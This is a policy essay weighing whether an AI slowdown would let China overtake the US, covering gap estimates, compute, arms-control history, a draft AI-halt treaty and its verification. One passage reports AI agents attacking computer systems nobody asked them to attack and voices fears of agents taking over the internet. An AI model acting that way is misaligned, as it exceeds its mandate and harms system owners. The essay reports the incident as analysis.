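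In *AI Dialogue with China*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, favors talking to Beijing without signing any agreement. It argues that if Washington limits its own AI firms, other countries can use the time to catch up or pull ahead.

McGuire, who led AI policy toward China in the Biden White House, thinks China is extremely unlikely to accept limits on its ability to close the gap, as he writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. The critics therefore disagree about whether China wants a treaty, and recent events favor McGuire, since Beijing denounced Amodei's proposal within days. Dodge and Hochberg mainly have in mind China's own 2025 plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which they expect to spread technology and let Beijing set the rules. China could want that organization and still oppose limits on AI. But if it isn't asking for limits, there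 is little evidence so far that it wants to agree to them in order to break them.

Dodge and Hochberg also say nobody can inspect or cap computing power, yet their policy requires Washington to know where the chips go. They admit some chips get past the current export controls. Denying chips to China can still work if some are smuggled in, since each one helps China only a little, whereas one large hidden project could defeat a pause.

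### The historical analogies

Dodge and Hochberg compare an AI agreement to the Versailles treaty and to Soviet arms control. Versailles limited only Germany, so it is a poor model for an agreement that would also bind the United States. They also concede that it failed because the Allies lacked the will to enforce it. The Soviet record is mixed. The germ-weapons program supports their charge of bad faith, but the allegations of oversized nuclear tests were never proven, and the largest Soviet missile gains of the 1970s were legal.

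R Street uses Japan's exit from the Washington Naval Treaty as its example of a state leaving an agreement while its former partners remain constrained, but that exit ended the main limits for everyone. R Street also thinks the treaty favored Japan, but without it Japan would have had to run an arms race against a far larger economy.

R Street's other example is the 1972 ban on germ weapons. R Street says the complying countries never saw the Soviet violation coming, which overlooks Washington's formal accusation in 1984. But it correctly identifies the most important similarity, which is that germ-weapons work and AI development both use equipment with ordinary civilian purposes, so a violator can look innocent for years. The analogy is good evidence that cheating on an AI agreement could go unnoticed, but it does little to show that the cheater would gain an advantage.

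### Beijing's fear of being frozen in second place

Chinese officials and commentators see the same proposals as a trap for China. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). The criticism has some basis, because Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world (quoted in The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). Amodei shares much of the fear of China behind the catch-up objection, which makes it harder for Beijing to believe that his plan is about safety.

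Chinese suspicion of arms control predates this dispute. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions to the United States hastened the Soviet Union's decline. When the two governments held their only official talks on AI safety, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire takes this as a sign that Beijing wanted technology more than safety. China's conduct would also make sense if Beijing saw the chip controls as the main limit already in force, and one that applies only to China.

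Trump thinks a slowdown would help China, and Beijing thinks it would keep America ahead. They are imagining different agreements, so their views don't necessarily conflict. Trump fears that American companies would slow down while Chinese companies carried on, whereas Beijing fears that both would slow down while the chip controls stayed in place.

Even "both stop" can mean two things. If each country freezes at its present level, China stays behind for as long as the freeze lasts. If the agreement instead sets a common ceiling at the level of the best American models, Chinese companies can legally work up to it and the American lead disappears. Japan's admirals and the American Congress argued over naval ratios in the 1920s for similar reasons, but they could count ships' tonnage, which is a clearer measure than any available for AI.

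### How large the American lead is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since then, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months. McGuire puts the gap at eight months. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that it could reach nine, partly because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a better model's answers).

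Other measures show a much smaller gap. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent.

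Estimates of China's lag in percentages and in months can both be right, because the same percentage gap can represent different amounts of time. Suppose the best American model scores 90 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 3 percent less, or 87.3. If American scores have been rising by 2.5 points a month, China is about one month behind. If they have been rising by only 0.25 points a month because the test has become too easy, China is almost 11 months behind. Both kinds of estimate cover only models that companies have released, so they leave out any unreleased models on either side.

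The gap in computing power is far wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted its cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the chips could draw, and used Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside. They estimated that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times as much. In a broad search, they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's.

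DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). But Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying these figures implies that Nvidia would produce roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028.

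Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips, so their disadvantage is smaller than Huawei's. American export policy could shrink it further. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

### Compute, models and military power

American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, even though the United States has much more computing power. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) attributes this partly to the fact that export controls affect a whole industry more than a single training run. A Chinese company can gather enough chips to train one excellent model and still be short of chips for serving customers or running many experiments at once.

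Copying also helps a rival catch up. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. Analysts also credit efficient engineering for the companies' progress. Anthropic argues that stopping distillation and tightening chip controls could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in both measures.

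Better models do not by themselves give a country military power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in the best model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and logistics are left out of the argument. Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks as well as people. A country could be months behind in models but ahead in fitting them to drones and factories.

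A government could even use its rival's models. Dodge and Hochberg recount how Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's programming tool in 2025 to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. A short lead in models probably matters soonest in cyberattacks, because a government can use new software at once, without waiting for factories.

A lead in AI would be most dangerous if it let one country disarm another. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI would not make a disarming nuclear strike reliable. The attacker could not rehearse the strike in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, random movements and computers cut off from any network. If Fearon is right, American nuclear forces would limit what China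 could do with a lead in AI, as they limited what Moscow could do with germ weapons. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly feared a disarming strike might still attack first.

### Racing, stopping together and stopping alone

In 1961, Fisk's panel judged a nuclear test ban by comparing three cases, and the same comparison works for a pause in AI. Suppose the United States has a seven-month lead and the pause lasts 12 months.

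In Case I, both countries race. If the recent average holds, the American lead a year later is still about seven months, but estimates differ widely. McGuire thinks much tighter export controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028, even though it steals American models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the current gap at only two to three months.

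In Case II, both stop. The lead stays at seven months under a freeze and can fall to zero under a common ceiling.

Case III, in which only the United States stops, is the one critics fear. Its outcome depends on how fast China progresses without American help. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, want researchers to estimate what the gap would be if America slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. Nobody knows the proportions. Unless otherwise noted, the table assumes that each part accounts for half of China's speed, where full speed is one month of progress per month.

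| What happens in China while only the United States stops | Position after 12 months |
|---|---|
| American help ends, and China moves at half speed | United States ahead by 1 month |
| China copies existing American models at full speed until it draws level, then moves at half speed | China ahead by 2.5 months |
| Software advances need little computing power, and China moves at full speed throughout | China ahead by 5 months |
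| Spies steal the best American model on the first day, and China then moves at half speed | China ahead by 6 months |
| All Chinese progress follows published American work, so China draws level and stalls | Level |

The outcome varies by seven months even though the lead and the length of the pause stay the same. Theft would also wipe out the lead in an open race, but American companies would immediately start building a new one. As the bottom row shows, if Chinese progress depends heavily on American papers and models, a pause that also kept new ones private would slow both countries down.

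Amodei proposes slowing down rather than halting, so China would catch up more slowly. Suppose American companies slow to half speed, making half a month's progress each month. China still makes half a month's progress on its own, and the help it gets from America falls in proportion, adding another quarter. China then gains a quarter of a month every month, and after a year the American lead has shrunk by three months, to four. *America First*, a newsletter essay from August, suggests that American companies might slow down together and keep their lead for this reason, but calls the idea speculation.

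### Three replies to the objection

Defenders of a slowdown point out that racing erodes the lead too. The gap shrank by about half, by Bloomberg's measure, while nobody was holding back. CEPA, a think tank, expects China to reach advanced AI within a handful of years whatever Washington does. A race also puts better American models on the market sooner, where others can copy them. Critics of a slowdown can answer that Washington could prevent some of this erosion by tightening chip controls and punishing distillation. And even if the lead is slowly shrinking, stopping alone could eliminate it within a year. The defenders' argument therefore undermines the belief that racing will keep America safely ahead, but it doesn't make stopping alone attractive.

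Another reply is that being first doesn't help if the technology endangers whoever builds it. Amodei cites an incident this summer in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet, and thinks an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce such risks. Miles Brundage argues in the RAND collection that competition is already making companies cut corners. Sarah Kreps, by contrast, suggests in the same volume that a faster and more open race might be safer, because she expects the most dangerous time to be the uncertain period before AGI, when rivals can easily misjudge each other.

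Even if Brundage is right, stopping alone would leave most of the danger in place. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10 percent if the builder rushes and 4 percent if the builder takes an extra year. If America stops and China rushes, the chance is still 10 percent, and Americans have less influence over how China builds the system. This reply is therefore a strong argument for stopping together. It also supports using part of a lead to be careful, but that requires having a lead. Milder limits would shorten a lead much less than stopping would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A rule that delayed each American model by two weeks for testing would shorten a seven-month lead by about half a month.

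Finally, a government can end a conditional pause if the other side cheats. Restarting should be easier than it was for the interwar navies, because the data centers would still exist and the engineers could keep working on safety. If the United States has a seven-month lead when both countries stop, China cheats at full speed, and the United States needs four months to notice and one to restart, the American lead shrinks to two months.

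That leaves little room for delay. Kennedy took nearly eight months to resume atmospheric testing after Moscow announced its breakout, which is longer than the whole American lead in AI. Amodei also says that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. If that let a cheat make two months of progress every month, China would gain ten months during the same five-month delay and end up three months ahead. Washington would then feel pressure to end the pause at the first suspicion, and so would Beijing. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* similarly argues that a freeze fails the moment one side suspects the other of breaking it. With a lead this short, a conditional pause protects the leader only if monitors can find a large secret project within a few months and the government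 has already decided how it will respond.

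## How proposed technology agreements guard against cheating

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty meant to detect cheating quickly and set the response in advance. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task) to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like present methods. Their draft would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt that might last decades. They concede that no government is ready to sign it, but the draft is detailed enough to show where a determined rival could still gain.

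### Limits on compute, chips and research

The draft measures training in FLOP (floating-point operations), the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform. It sets four rules:

- Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must hand over its code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal.
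- Further training of a model that already exists may not exceed 10^23.

The ceiling on training compute is below what leading models already used in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared sites open to inspectors. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data center. Tracking is feasible because very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.

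The table uses the draft's assumptions about chip speed to show how quickly a hidden cluster could break the rules. The middle column extends the calculation to a run 100 times the limit.

| Hidden cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Could authorities find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easily |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Probably |
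| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | Unclear, and hard below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Hard |

A cluster of 1,000 chips might escape notice and could break the limit in 12 days, but it would need three years for the larger run. That delay is reassuring only while dangerous models need large runs. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10^24 could achieve what previously took 2.7 × 10^25.

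The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over scattered chips, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers, which makes the research restrictions the hardest part of the draft to verify.

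### Who could order an inspection

A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that didn't settle the complaint, an Executive Council could order an inspection, and the accused government would have to open the site within 24 hours. The whole procedure would take about a week, which is short even compared with a seven-month lead.

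But the council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only by consensus, so each could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, prevents such vetoes by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

Unlike inspections, the use of force does not require the suspect's consent. If a party has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, it may take "Protective Actions", from hacking to military strikes on data centers, and the other parties promise not to treat these as aggression. Sanctions should normally come first. A suspect could therefore be attacked after refusing an inspection that might have cleared it. Without an inspection, its accuser would have to rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers. The parties promise asylum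 to whistleblowers.

Iklé wanted the victim of a violation to respond by arming. The draft rules out the AI equivalent, because Scher and colleagues think a race would endanger everyone. That leaves sanctions and force. They cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran, unlike either superpower, had no nuclear weapons. A threat by one superpower to bomb the other's data centers is hard to believe, so a violator might dismiss it.

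### Where a rival could still gain

The draft covers covert violations most thoroughly. Investigators could compare sales records with declared chips, look for unexplained power lines and question the technicians who install cooling equipment. This would be a large task because Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If one percent of the higher figure, or 10,000 chips, stayed hidden in one place, that cluster could reach 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day.

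The draft deals less with convergence, in which the weaker side catches up. It stops companies from training better models, but chip sales between members would be approved by default. China could then buy the chips that Washington now withholds and narrow the American lead in computing power, which is much larger than the American lead in models. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's consent. The technical body would also pass everything it learned to both governments, including information about approved training runs. China could use this information to study American methods, although these runs could use only techniques from an approved list.

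A country could also gain ground without cheating. Companies could keep running existing models and developing specialized AI for purposes such as robotics and medicine, so a country that was better at using AI would continue to pull ahead. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could probably not do much to advance AI research. But if AI now helps to build its successors, as Amodei says, a country could use the models it is allowed to run for banned research.

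To prevent breakout, the draft requires any country that wants to leave to give a year's notice and to give up or disable its large clusters during that year. A superpower that had decided to race would be unlikely to comply, and a data center with 100,000 H100s could exceed the limit in an afternoon. Destroying all AI chips would make breakout take perhaps a decade, but Scher and colleagues think the chips are too useful to destroy. They mention other options, such as switches that let each side permanently shut off the other's clusters, though a cheating country could use such a switch against an honest partner.

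Outsiders could not buy AI chips from members and would face the same threat of force. The draft treats outsiders as a serious problem because it predicts that a pause by the United States and China alone would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, could probably not join as a state, so the draft suggests that it accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

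### How more monitoring can leave more doubt

Daley (2026) examines a much less demanding agreement in *Proving the Negative*, an essay for War on the Rocks. The United States and China would both keep developing AI, but each would declare any training run above an agreed size in advance and let the other side monitor it. An undeclared run of that size would be a violation. The agreement would give both sides warning without slowing either.

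Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10^25 FLOP, and inspectors want to know whether a data center with 10,000 H100s, which could exceed that limit in 12 days, has done so. Counting the chips shows only that a violation is possible. Power records show that the chips were busy, but they could have been serving customers. Records of traffic between the chips help more, because training moves far more data between them than serving customers does. To check whether several small jobs were parts of one large run, inspectors might have to examine the work itself. These inspections could also reveal how a leading company trains its models, how quickly the country can mobilize computing power, and which military programs share the building.

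The host withholds some records because it fears spying. Politicians who dislike the agreement point to the gaps and demand a stricter standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more access, which makes the host more afraid of spying. Better technology may not help, because software that can spot a hidden run in sparse data can also extract secrets from that data, including data inspectors stored years earlier. This implies that better monitoring can make agreement harder, a problem that goes beyond the familiar conflict between transparency and security.

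Daley illustrates the politics with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it could accept, not on seismology.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring equipment should reveal whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, and that the country should be able to check what the equipment has revealed. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a similar approach under the INF Treaty. Inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the legal SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They used a detector to measure neutrons from the warheads without taking the missiles apart.

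Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, presented their paper at a leading machine-learning conference to persuade AI researchers to develop such tools. They focus on military AI, and they find no method that can show whether a model will make decisions that escalate a war. They suggest studying whether limiting compute only for military systems would reduce the danger without restricting civilian companies. But armed forces increasingly get their AI from civilian companies, as the paper describes, so a government could train a model in a commercial data center and adapt it for war afterward. Fujimoto and Benz concede that military AI is probably even harder to verify than germ weapons.

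Another weakness of Daley's agreement is that a government has little reason to warn its rival if it thinks a short lead could become a permanent monopoly. Monitors would also be too late to warn the rival if they discovered a violation after the model was finished and copied. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and escalating penalties, such as tighter inspections and then the loss of access to the other side's market.

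### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

The order of an agreement's steps can also favor one side. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy with AI in mind. In the version Oppenheimer helped write, an international authority would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the system collapsed.

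Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and an end to the Security Council veto in atomic matters. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could learn Soviet secrets and then halt the process. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and Baruch wanted them to reveal both before the United States committed itself.

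The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. All atomic bombs would be destroyed within three months, and the veto would remain. In the final vote in December 1946, ten countries supported Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Both countries continued their nuclear programs during the talks, so the 1949 Soviet test is not an example of a rival catching up during restraint. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that AI differs from the early bomb in important ways. Private companies build AI, it is harder to verify from outside, and more of it may always be useful.

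MIRI's plan would still have the problem of sequence. In an early stage, the two governments would tell each other where their data centers are and how powerful they are. Although both would disclose the same information, China would be revealing how few chips it has while American chip controls were still in force. Chinese officials who already see AI limits as a trap would probably object as Wallace did.

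The old dispute over whether countries could veto punishment is relevant too. Zaidi and Dafoe think such a veto was probably worthless, because the only real sanction was war, which no vote could prevent. A veto over inspections, as in MIRI's draft, matters more because it can stop inspectors from learning the facts.

### A limit that outsiders can see

Some limits can be verified without inspectors. In April 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive tests of missiles launched from the ground at satellites. Five months earlier, Russia had blown up one of its own satellites in such a test, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. A Chinese test in 2007 had left about 3,000. Radars in several countries track this debris, so a country could not hide a violation.

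By the end of 2023, 37 countries had made the pledge, including Britain, Japan and all members of the European Union. The UN General Assembly had endorsed the idea in December 2022 by 155 votes to nine. But Russia, China and India, the only countries besides the United States that had ever destroyed a satellite with such a missile, did not join. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained.

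The United States gave up very little by pledging not to destroy satellites in missile tests. It had last shot one down in 2008, using a type of missile-defense interceptor it still has. Under the pledge, it can still build such weapons, test them against an empty point in space, and develop jammers and lasers. It also has more satellites than any other country, so it suffers most from debris. Russia and China can still run destructive tests and could learn something from them, but they could do so before the pledge too. They object that the pledge does not ban the weapons themselves.

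By the standard of Downs and colleagues, this agreement is shallow, since most of its members would have acted much the same without it. Large AI data centers are almost as visible as debris in orbit, but a satellite photograph can't show what the chips inside are doing.

### Which safeguards have worked before

Staying ready to resume the restricted activity has the best historical support. It worked under the 1963 safeguards and the ABM Treaty, while the United States was slower to resume nuclear testing after the earlier moratorium because its readiness had decayed. For AI, readiness would mean keeping data centers intact, staff in practice and a plan for restarting. This conflicts with MIRI's aims, because the same preparations that let the leader restart quickly would also help a rival break out of the agreement quickly.

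Limits that depend on what others do also have a good precedent. After Japan left the naval talks in 1936, the United States, Britain and France agreed to limit battleship guns to 14 inches, but to raise the limit to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose without anyone having to prove cheating, and the next American battleships carried 16-inch guns. Such a clause protects against open refusal but not against secret preparation like the Soviet Union's before it ended the test moratorium.

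Short terms have a mixed record. Eisenhower first suspended nuclear testing for one year, but the short term did not keep the test sites ready. The five-year missile freeze of 1972 worked better, since both sides kept to it after it expired while they negotiated a successor. For AI, the best argument for short terms is that the limits go out of date. MIRI's draft has no end date and schedules a review every three years, but a threefold improvement each year multiplies to a factor of 27 over that time. The draft partly makes up for this by letting the head of the technical body tighten the limits immediately for 30 days.

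Few treaties have included agreed responses to violations. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a "snapback" clause that let any of the major powers in the deal restore UN sanctions without facing a Russian or Chinese veto. The United States left the deal in 2018. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Iran did not go back to the deal's limits. An agreed response can remove the other parties' excuse for doing nothing, but it may not make the violator comply.

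### What governments are discussing

Official diplomacy is far from any of this. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that the British prime minister was offering his country as an honest broker. In 2027, Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. On 30 November, Burnham named the proposed agreement the "Manchester Compact" and warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement.

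*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces an AI law at home.

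None of the four aims caps compute or slows development. A country that signed would give up little, so its rivals would have little to exploit. Independent checking would probably be the most useful part for later limits, because it would give inspectors practice inside AI companies. Daley points out that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor nuclear explosions, and negotiators later built those methods into the 1996 test ban. AI is moving too fast to wait that long, so Daley wants joint trials of monitoring methods to begin before governments negotiate, without official backing if necessary.
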